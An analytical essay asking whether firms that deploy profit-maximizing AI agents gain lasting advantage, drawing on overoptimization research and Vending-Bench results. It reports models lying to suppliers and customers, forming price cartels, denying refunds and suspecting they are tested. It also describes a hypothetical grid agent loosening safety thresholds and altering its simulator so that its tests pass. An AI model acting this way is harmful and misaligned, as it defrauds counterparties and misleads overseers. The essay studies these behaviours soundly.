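# Whether deploying maximizing AI agents is self-limiting or self-reinforcing for defectors

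## What does it mean for defection to limit or reinforce itself?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal through its own actions, with little or no human oversight. It can use tools, act on the web, create files and delegate tasks to other agents. This roughly follows the definition by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the second *International AI Safety Report*. A business can give an agent a goal with no upper limit, such as the highest possible sales, or a goal that the agent can finish. Some safety researchers think agents with unlimited goals are dangerous in principle. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024), from SatisfIA, a research project on alternatives to such agents, starts from the concern that there may be no objective function (a formula that scores outcomes) that a very capable agent could safely maximize.

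Firms could reach a common understanding that they will deploy only agents with bounded goals. Each firm would then be tempted to defect by giving its agent an unlimited goal while the others keep to the understanding. Defection is self-limiting if the unlimited goal hurts the firm that chose it, through mistakes, lost customers or fines, until the firm gives it up. But if the extra earnings pay for further growth, so that the firms that held back have to follow or shrink, defection is self-reinforcing.

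### Two purchasing agents

Suppose a manufacturer spends $100 million a year on parts and puts an AI agent in charge of buying them. If the instruction is "cut costs as far as possible", this is a maximizing agent. Even after saving 5%, it keeps switching suppliers, delaying payments and rewriting contracts as long as it expects some move to lower the bill. A limited-ambition agent might instead be told to "reach a 5% saving, then stop", and would close the task once it had signed contracts that deliver the saving. The manufacturer can also limit the agent's means, with a fixed list of suppliers, a budget for the search, or a deadline.

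The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that real decision-makers lack the information and computing power to find the best option overall, as *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) recounts. Instead they "satisfice", which means they set an aspiration level for each thing they care about and accept an option that reaches all of them. For the manufacturer this might mean parts that are 5% cheaper, arrive within ten days and have few defects. The level need not be low. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess, 2025) modelled a time-limited search among strategies with uncertain rewards. In that model, the best threshold for "good enough" was finite but above average, and too much ambition hurt results more than too much caution.

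The SatisfIA glossary uses "maximizer" in a narrower, technical sense, for an agent whose decision procedure takes an objective function and searches for the action with the highest expected score. A purchasing agent built on a language model may not do this. For competition between firms, the relevant facts are the task a firm gives its agent and whether anything in that task tells the agent to stop. The same model can therefore be a maximizing agent in one company and a limited-ambition agent in another.

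The words "then stop" matter because capping the reward doesn't by itself make an agent stop. Suppose the manufacturer caps the reward so that any saving of 5% or more earns full marks. An agent that maximizes this capped score still has a reason to carry on, because it can always check the invoices again and raise its certainty of success from 99% to 99.9%. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) raises a further problem. For any goal, the expected result is at least as good with a maximizer working on it as with a satisficer. So a satisficer that can build or become a maximizer has an easy way to reach its target, and nothing in the target forbids it. Commenters replied that this depends on how one defines a satisficer. An agent that values savings up to 5% and nothing beyond would be indifferent between staying as it is and becoming a maximizer. But indifference wouldn't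 prevent the change, so a firm that wants an agent with limited ambition has to make sure the limit also binds any other agents that agent hires.

### Who counts as a defector

A restraint norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, that firms deploy only limited-ambition agents. A restrained firm follows the norm, while a defector deploys maximizing agents as others follow it. The term "defector" comes from game theory, where defecting means taking advantage of others' cooperation, and it does not imply that the firm has broken any law.

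Defection in this sense is an act of the deployer, the company that sets the agent to work on a goal. The developer is the company that builds the underlying model. One company can be both, but they are often separate businesses with separate interests. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction in its definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The manufacturer with the purchasing agent is a deployer, and its model supplier may know nothing about the instruction to cut costs without limit.

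### Net advantage

Whether defection pays depends on two quantities. Let G be the defector's extra earnings per period, compared with what the same firm would have earned with a limited-ambition agent. Let L be the extra losses that it should expect to bear itself in that period, which means the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The net advantage of defecting is then

D = G − L.

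Invented figures for the manufacturer show how D can vary. The limited-ambition agent saves $5 million a year and, for simplicity, carries no extra risk. The maximizing agent saves more, but it squeezes suppliers, and if one goes bankrupt, production would halt at a cost of $20 million. The manufacturer can make the maximizing agent push harder by giving it a stronger model, more time or more freedom to act.

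| How hard the agent pushes | Total saving | G | Yearly chance of a $20m loss | L | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately | $8m | $3m | 5% | $1m | $2m |
| Hard | $11m | $6m | 10% | $2m | $4m |
| As hard as it can | $13m | $8m | 50% | $10m | −$2m |

At the hardest setting, defection is worse than restraint. The purchasing bill is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the profit the manufacturer wants, and the agent has pushed this proxy so hard that profit suffers. AI researchers call this overoptimization. But a manufacturer that understands these figures will not go back to the 5% target. It will ease off to the setting in the middle row, which earns it $4 million more than restraint. Losses at the hardest setting therefore deter only the most reckless defectors. Defection fully undoes itself only if D is negative at every setting a firm would choose. A restraint norm also has to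 specify how tight a limit must be, since a careful defector can point to limits of its own.

L includes only own losses, which reduce the defector's payoff, and excludes external losses, which fall on others. If the cheapest supplier saves money by dumping solvents in a river, the harm falls on people downstream and D does not change. D changes only if a court, a regulator or angry customers impose a loss on the manufacturer, which turns some of the external loss into an own loss. Bengio and colleagues note that many potential harms from AI affect third parties, and that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), give the same explanation for older races to the bottom, in which competitors lowered a safety standard in turn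 for fear of losing to those who already had. They argue that these races happened because companies could leave others to bear the losses from poor safety, and ended once regulation made the companies bear those losses themselves. In the terms used here, regulation raised L until D was no longer worth having.

### How D can move

Defection is self-limiting if D falls below zero as the agent pushes harder, as time passes, or as defectors multiply. The table illustrates the effect of pushing harder. D could fall over time if suppliers noticed that the manufacturer's agent always came back for another discount and they began to pad their opening quotes, so that G shrank every year. D could also fall as more manufacturers defect. If ten of them press the same suppliers for discounts, each can get less, and regulators who would ignore the practice in one firm may investigate once it is common.

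Defection is self-reinforcing if D grows with accumulated gains or with the number of defectors. The manufacturer might spend its extra $4 million on lower prices, win customers from its rivals, and place larger orders, which would help it negotiate better terms the next year. Or the suppliers might recover the discounts they gave to defectors by charging restrained firms more, so each new defector would raise costs for the firms still practising restraint.

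These possibilities can coexist. D might rise with the number of defectors for years, then collapse for all of them at once when a supplier they share fails. D might also stay at $2 million regardless of how many defect. In that case, defection neither limits nor reinforces itself, but it remains profitable, and actors gradually abandon the norm.

D can also fall because restraint has disappeared. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models a population of selfish people and conditional cooperators, who will cooperate if they expect the same in return. Everyone chooses between an AI that can only cooperate and an AI that can also cheat. Others can see the choice, so choosing the restricted AI makes a user's promise to cooperate credible and wins cooperation from willing partners. It also reveals that the user cannot retaliate. Selfish people with the unrestricted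 AI exploit such users, earn more and become more common, while the conditional cooperators dwindle until nobody wants the restricted AI. By then the exploiters' advantage, D, has also fallen to zero, because nobody is left to exploit.

Ao and Wu's restricted AI rules out cheating, which is different from having a bounded goal, and their model tracks how human preferences evolve and includes no firms. I would therefore not use it to forecast what purchasing agents will do, but it does show that a shrinking advantage proves little unless restrained firms are still there to benefit. People in the model can also refuse to deal with anyone who uses the unrestricted AI. In one equilibrium (a stable pattern of choices), everyone adopts the restricted AI and refuses to deal with users of the unrestricted one, and selfish people gain nothing over cooperators. Other equilibria still favour the selfish.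 The manufacturer's suppliers could try something similar by turning away maximizing agents, if they could tell which agents were maximizing.

### Three endings

A firm that defects can fail alone. The manufacturer's agent drives away its best suppliers, deliveries stop, and competitors whose agents settled for 5% gain the manufacturer's customers. Other firms see this and have a selfish reason to keep to the norm.

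The defector can also fail and harm others. If the bankrupt supplier made a part that the whole industry needs, restrained firms would stop production too, although they did nothing to cause the bankruptcy. The damage could be far larger. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, gave the example of correlated AI agents setting off a financial meltdown. Narayanan and Kapoor generally expect careless firms to lose, but they make an exception for a company so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little comfort. Their example in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data.

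Defection can also reinforce itself, if the defector wins and rivals copy it. The manufacturer keeps its lower costs and takes market share, and the remaining firms remove the limits from their own agents one after another. No one has to plan this. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), altered copies of profitable agents replaced bankrupt ones.

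Only the lone failure protects restrained firms. In the other endings, they fail along with the defector or give up their restraint. D is negative in both the lone failure and the shared one, so telling them apart also requires knowing how much of the harm falls outside the firm. Reckless companies may well suffer for their recklessness, as is commonly argued, but their careful competitors may suffer too.

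### Why the answer matters

If defection limits itself, a restraint norm needs little enforcement. Firms that break it will mostly regret it, and public authorities can concentrate on protecting bystanders in the meantime. If defection reinforces itself, small early breaches matter most. One defector with a slight lead is easy to stop, but once half the firms in a market have defected, the other half may have no viable way to keep following the norm. An enforcer who waits for clear evidence of harm would then miss the chance to stop defection while it is still easy.

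The Knight First Amendment Institute essay comes closest to the self-limiting view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to be too error-prone to make business sense. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned, long before anyone trusted it with a consequential decision. They also want regulation where markets fall short. In a follow-up for the Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they acknowledge that many readers find their framework useful for economics but remain unconvinced about safety.

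*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that defection reinforces itself, as part of a broader claim that selection favours ruthless agents. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught. The second agent may seldom use the extra options, but it does better whenever they are useful. Companies that resist such agents lose ground to companies that adopt them, and companies with less capable designs copy the more capable ones.

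Much of this disagreement is about L. The robot's owner shuts it down because the consequences of the theft fall directly on the owner. Hendrycks is considering an agent that breaks the rules only when its deployer is likely to get away with it, so most of the loss falls on other people. A more capable agent might make fewer of the clumsy errors that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to stop it, and might also be better at keeping its deployer's losses small while the harm to others grows.

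## When does pushing an objective harder hurt the deployer?

The manufacturer's purchasing agent, when set to push hardest, did worse than a limited-ambition agent because it cut the bill at the expense of profit. Economists and AI researchers explain such failures with Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Whether this effect would restrain a defector depends on how hard an agent can push before results get worse, how steeply they decline, and who bears the losses.

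### Three possible outputs

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, illustrates the problem with a system that can give three different answers to a request. The answers' true quality, the probability that the user would find them acceptable, is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The system has access only to a proxy score, which is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, say a confident tone, that the third answer has in abundance. The proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

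Before any optimization, the system gives each of the first two answers with probability 0.49 and the third with probability 0.02, so average true quality is 0.743. The proxy looks useful at this stage because it ranks the two common answers correctly, and the third, which it misranks, rarely appears. But the third answer has the highest proxy score, so a system that maximizes the score will always choose it, and true quality drops to 0.4.

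The drop does not begin at once. In Gans's formula, optimization multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(score/λ) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A smaller λ means harder optimization. Working the formula through for a few values gives this:

| Optimization | Probability of the third answer | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
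| λ = 0.05 | 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| λ = 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| λ = 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Maximum | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Gentle optimization mostly replaces the second answer with the first, which is an improvement, but harder optimization replaces the first with the third. The proxy score rises in every row, so a manager who watched only the score would see steady progress.

### Where the peak lies

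Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model (a network that scores answers) instead. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its scoring, optimized a language model against these proxies, and checked the results with the gold model. They used two optimization methods. Best-of-n generates n answers from the language model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning trains the language model itself to produce higher-scoring answers.

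To measure how much optimization had taken place, they used KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms here and below. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

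Here α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.00 when d = 2, or a KL divergence of 4. A deployer reaches this peak by choosing the best of about 147 answers. The gain is 0.83 with 10 answers, 0.95 with 1,000, and 0.66 with 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried. It would only disappear at around 24 million answers. Overoptimization does hurt the deployer in this example, but only weakly, since using almost seven times the best number of answers loses 5% of the gain.

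The peak also moves as measurement improves. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores. In the example, halving β doubles both the best value of d and the gain, so a firm that can afford better measurement can safely push harder. The reinforcement learning curve is also fairly general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it fits training methods that use no separate reward model.

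Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. If a proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true quality on average, so pushing harder still helps the deployer. For quality to fall, the proxy's errors have to be concentrated in the cases that optimization favors. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives a reason to expect this: imperfect measures track a goal less closely at the extremes, which is where heavy optimization leads.

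### How much effort the data can support

The 2022 curves did not establish how the best amount of optimization depends on the amount of evidence about what people want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address this with a simple law. Let K be the KL divergence that the deployer allows and M the number of comparisons, each recording which of two answers someone preferred. The achievable gain then grows roughly as

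√min(K, log M).

More optimization helps as long as K is smaller than log M. Beyond that point, there is not enough data to identify which of the remaining options are better. Further optimization is wasted, and it may do harm if the optimizer starts to exploit errors in the proxy.

The logarithm comes from a selection problem. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the quality of the rest is unknown. If true quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M answers will on average be at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. No optimization method can exceed this limit, because it is set by the information in the data. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

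For a defector, this means steeply diminishing returns. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only 41%. This doesn't necessarily protect restrained firms' earnings, because a slight lead in quality can be worth a great deal if a buyer gives the whole contract to the best offer. A business agent can also keep collecting evidence after deployment, since every sale or cancelled order is information about what its owner wants. These experiments scored text with a fixed model, so I would expect the general shape of the curve, but not the numbers, to apply to business agents.

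### What the objective leaves out

A proxy can also fail because it omits things the deployer cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the machine can improve the attributes in its objective only by sacrificing the others.

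The paper's example is a content recommender, but the same equations apply to the manufacturer. Suppose it values low prices, fast delivery, few defects and its suppliers' goodwill. It gives each a score and adds the scores. The squares of the four scores can total at most 100, so each further point on one attribute requires giving up more of the others. The manufacturer starts with 1 for price, 1 for speed, 7 for defects and 7 for goodwill, a total of 16.

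The manufacturer's agent has an objective that includes only price and speed. At first, pursuing it helps the manufacturer. If the agent trades evenly between the attributes, all four scores reach 5, for a total of 20, the highest possible. But price and speed can still improve, so the agent continues until each is at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than before the manufacturer had an agent. If the manufacturer had told the agent to stop when price and speed reached 5, the total would have stayed at 20.

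The general theorem is harsher. Under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed objective that omits at least one attribute eventually pushes the person's utility below any level one cares to name. It makes no difference which attributes the objective includes or how the machine optimizes. The conditions are:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Diminishing benefits and rising costs for each attribute tend to produce this.
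- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the manufacturer's case the scores stop at zero, which caps the loss.

The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the person keeps revising the objective to cover whatever currently matters most, utility rises, provided that the machine doesn't waste resources or change things too much between revisions. If the machine instead holds every omitted attribute at its starting level, each gain on a suitably chosen objective also raises utility. A manufacturer that reviews its agent every Monday, and adds defects to the objective when they start to rise, may never reach the bad end of the curve, as long as the agent can't do too much damage in a week.

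### More capable agents

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that as an agent becomes more capable, it will eventually do far worse with the same objective. They study objectives, such as "earn as much as possible", that score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. In their model, an agent that acts at random achieves little but does little damage, because serious damage takes skill. A highly skilled agent with a badly specified objective can remake its surroundings to suit that objective, and the result is unlikely to be what its designer wanted.

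To keep such an agent above a safety threshold, the designer has to convey a minimum amount of information about its preferences:

minimum information = D / p.

D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value the agent would produce by pursuing an arbitrary objective. It is large if safe outcomes are rare. The other term, p, is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the single most attainable outcome if it tried. It appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which good outcomes will be available, so they have to describe many alternatives.

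Whether the minimum is out of reach depends on the figures. If the threshold is 0.5, the corresponding value for an arbitrary objective is 0.01, and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Any company could supply that much, though doing so wouldn't guarantee safety. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The simplest version of their theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They argue that generalizing between similar outcomes would not solve the designer's problem, though they leave a fuller treatment for later work.

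Their coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The grid has improved by the agent's measure, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has risen. The designer could forbid these tricks after learning of them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

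Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' law. Even if the designer can convey only a little information, some objective, pursued at some level of optimization pressure, does better than an uninformed agent would. The right limit on capability therefore prevents catastrophe and still produces value. This is an existence proof, so it doesn't show a firm where the limit is.

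These results are compatible with the 2022 experiments, in which a language model of 6 billion parameters overoptimized no more than one of 1.2 billion. Those models only wrote answers for a scorer, whereas the more capable agent in the catastrophe model knows more about its environment and can reach outcomes that nobody thought to rule out. That agent also optimizes its objective at the time of deployment, but many real agents run on models whose training has ended, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such agents are safe. I take their work as a good reason to expect trouble from very capable maximizing agents, but not as a forecast of when a purchasing agent would start losing its owner money.

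### When more optimization keeps helping

Optimizing some proxies harder never reduces true quality. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under best-of-n and similar methods, true quality changes direction at most once as optimization increases. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on where the proxy's errors are.

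*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a proxy does no damage if it overrates everything by the same amount, because it still ranks the options correctly. If the manufacturer's agent leaves out a delivery charge that is identical for every supplier, it will still choose the cheapest one, however hard it searches.

Errors near the top of the ranking matter much more. Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers and made the proxy misleading only for the 5% with the highest scores. They compared ordinary best-of-n, which picks the top-scoring of n answers, with a softer rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring one. Once n reached about 50, the softer rule gave about 10% higher expected quality. A proxy can therefore be right about 95% of the options and still mislead an agent that always picks the highest-scoring one.

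### When a decline would deter a defector

Overoptimization makes defection self-limiting only under three conditions, each of which can fail: the defector's own payoff must fall, the defector must notice, and it must have no easy way to fix the problem while continuing to maximize.

The harm can be hard for a firm to notice, because the number it watches is often the proxy itself. Wahi describes a production system in which an AI judge checked whether another model's explanations matched the expected reasoning. After an automatic change to that model's instructions, the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had picked up vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but it was no more precise at identifying defects than before. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a worse case. A mislabelled example made correct warnings about missing tax clauses look like errors, so the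 optimization process deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job.

A firm with this problem might carry on for a long time, because firms don't learn restraint from losses they can't trace to a cause. The losses could still shrink it, so the market might remove a defector that never understood what was wrong.

A firm that does notice can usually retune. Under the methods that Khalaf and colleagues study, true quality has at most one peak as optimization increases, so their HedgeTune algorithm can find it. HedgeTune calculates how hard to optimize from a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true scores. The true scores are the expensive part, although a firm might obtain them from customers, experts or a stronger model. It may also have to repeat the tuning for each new model. In *Failure Modes of Maximum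 Entropy RLHF* (2025), the amount of optimization that training tolerated varied between models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, although some of that variation could be chance because each setting was run only once.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They want a principled limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI, since going too far could cause an irreversible loss of control. This is compatible with HedgeTune if we account for how much harm each kind of failure does. The manufacturer can find the peak by going past it, losing a few suppliers and easing off, but a grid operator can't use a catastrophic blackout to find its limit. I therefore think overoptimization is a serious check where a deployer couldn't recover from the first bad failure, and a weak one where mistakes are frequent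 and do little harm. Most commercial uses that a firm would try first are probably of the second kind.

The remaining condition, that the defector's own payoff falls, is the most important one. It depends on the difference between a bad proxy, where the agent pursues something other than what its deployer wants, and external harm, where the agent may do exactly what its deployer wants at someone else's expense. Goodhart's law, as it applies to the deployer, concerns only bad proxies.

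Suppose the manufacturer replaces "cut the purchasing bill" with an accurate measure of long-term profit that accounts for defects, late deliveries and the risk that a supplier goes bankrupt. The agent stops squeezing fragile suppliers, but it still buys from the one that dumps solvents in the river as long as the expected fines are smaller than the savings. The overoptimization curves no longer give the manufacturer a reason to limit the agent. Gans proves that when the score matches what the deployer values and that objective stays the same, optimization never leaves the deployer worse off than at the start, but this result doesn't account for harm to people downstream.

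The theorem on omitted attributes works the same way. The omitted attributes are ones that the person in the model values, so the river counts only if the manufacturer cares about it. One can also apply the theorem to society as a whole, with profit as the incomplete objective and clean water as one of the attributes it omits. If the theorem's conditions hold, maximizing profit eventually makes society worse off. But the manufacturer, not society, decides whether to keep the agent running, and its profits may have risen the whole time.

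## Do maximizing agents earn more in experiments and markets?

The manufacturer's profits could rise throughout, but so far the only figures showing this are invented. Measuring G, the extra earnings from an unlimited goal, would require running the same agent under a bounded instruction in some runs and an unbounded one in others. The published evidence is less direct. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated vending business, compares many AI models under a single maximizing instruction. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) compares language models before and after they were trained to win over an audience. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and colleagues, 2020) compares German petrol stations that had adopted pricing software with stations that had not.

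### A year with a vending machine

In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make money. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves deliveries from storage into the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the season, the weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, and reliable ones can go out of business. Unhappy customers demand refunds. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the model fails to pay this for more than ten days in a row.

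The Vending-Bench instructions say the model's primary goal is to maximize "profits and your bank account balance", and that only the final balance will count. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes a blunter wording, "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". Neither version sets a balance that is enough, so every model in the test is a maximizing agent. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the headline score is usually an average of five runs.

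Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, the Vending-Bench Arena, where several models manage machines at the same location. The models can email each other, trade and cooperate, but each is scored on its own balance.

### The results of 2026

In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a record with an average balance of $8,018, 46% more than Google's Gemini 3 Pro had made. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Inc., it colluded on prices, lied to suppliers about exclusivity and lied to customers about refunds, among other things. Claude World reports that it got a 40% discount by falsely promising loyalty to a supplier. In the Arena, it organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and Futurism reports that it sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

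Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat the next Claude model, Opus 4.7, in the Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) attributes this news to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was citing Andon Labs' results and had an interest in them. Altman said GPT-5.5 used clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Andon Labs' later posts support his description of GPT-5.5. But when each model ran its business alone, Opus 4.7 had earned more, $10,937 to GPT-5.5's $7,524.

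Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned much less. It still joined price cartels, though less often than earlier Claude models, and Andon Labs found none of those models' other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. Its losses came mostly from basic errors. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It accepted supplier prices about twice those Opus 4.7 negotiated. It often left the machine mostly empty, and in the Arena it refused to lower the price of a Coke that had stopped selling, citing "premium positioning".

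Opus 4.8 did much worse at its maximum thinking setting than at a lower one, where it still did worse than Opus 4.7. At the maximum setting, it wrote about five times as much private reasoning, so it ran out of working memory and had to condense its records more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it lost track of its own business. The bank balance was exactly what the deployer wanted, so the agent had become worse at pursuing an accurate measure rather than overoptimizing a flawed one.

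Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in June in which Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose a cartel. Fable 5 finished behind both Opus 4.8, which accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5, which never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This is weak evidence that Fable 5 is more prone to collude, because if the two models were equally prone, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about one time in ten.

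The July Arena set Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026). Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) counts eleven agreements broken by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed. Some coverage, including TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), reported $11,182 as Opus 5's result in competition, but that figure is its average from running the business alone.

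Two OpenAI models then beat every earlier score. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports averages of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra and $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol. Astra never lied, but Sol lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Sol also won three of four Arena games against Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7.

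### Did the misconduct pay?

The table lists each model's average when working alone and the conduct that Andon Labs described, some of which took place in the Arena.

| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept unpaid goods |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
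| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceptive and power-seeking |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels, lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Cartels, lies, unpaid refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, never joined a cartel |

The models with the cleanest records are at the top and the bottom of the leaderboard, so conduct is a poor predictor of earnings, and skill is a better one. Andon Labs finds that the best models keep working steadily through the whole year and buy their stock cheaply, by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. Several of the gaps in earnings between models are also too small to be meaningful. For example, Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245, but the leaderboard gives a margin of ±$2,094 on Opus 5's average.

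The two declines in earnings among Claude models coincided with better behaviour. Opus 4.8 gave up most of its predecessors' deception and earned less, and Opus 5.5 gave up collusion and earned $1,947 less than Opus 5. But giving up collusion cannot explain either decline, because these models were working alone and had no rivals to collude with.

Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers in its negotiations and paid about half as much as Opus 4.8, and some of that saving may have come from the lies. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By this standard, Opus 5.5 lied when it told a supplier that it was paying $1.00 for a soda that cost it $1.35 elsewhere. The supplier matched the invented price, which was 26% below the real one, although Opus 5.5 might have got the same discount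 by asking firmly. Astra's record suggests that a good enough negotiator doesn't need to lie.

Penalties in the simulation are also light. The Arena has a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, and Opus 4.8 considered using it before joining one cartel. It decided that the rules allowed price coordination, then raised its main drink prices by about 34%. A real shopkeeper who coordinated prices would risk prosecution in many countries. The test also ends after a year, so it leaves out any earnings a model would later lose through a damaged reputation. The dishonest models' earnings are best read as earnings before most of L is deducted.

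Some models recognize that they are being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in Vending-Bench 2 in November. The model recalled details from a paper about the benchmark and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. It bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. A model that doubts its customers exist may cheat them more readily than it would real people, or it may run the business less seriously. Either would make its simulated balance a poor forecast of what it would earn for a company.

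### Maximizers against one another

Models earned less in the Arena than alone. GPT-6 Sol's average fell from $14,428 to $10,530, Grok 4.7's from $10,537 to $7,930, and Opus 5.5's from $9,235 to $8,094. In July, Opus 5's earnings had dropped by more than a third. A firm that tested a maximizing agent without competitors would therefore overestimate what the agent would earn in a market full of similar agents.

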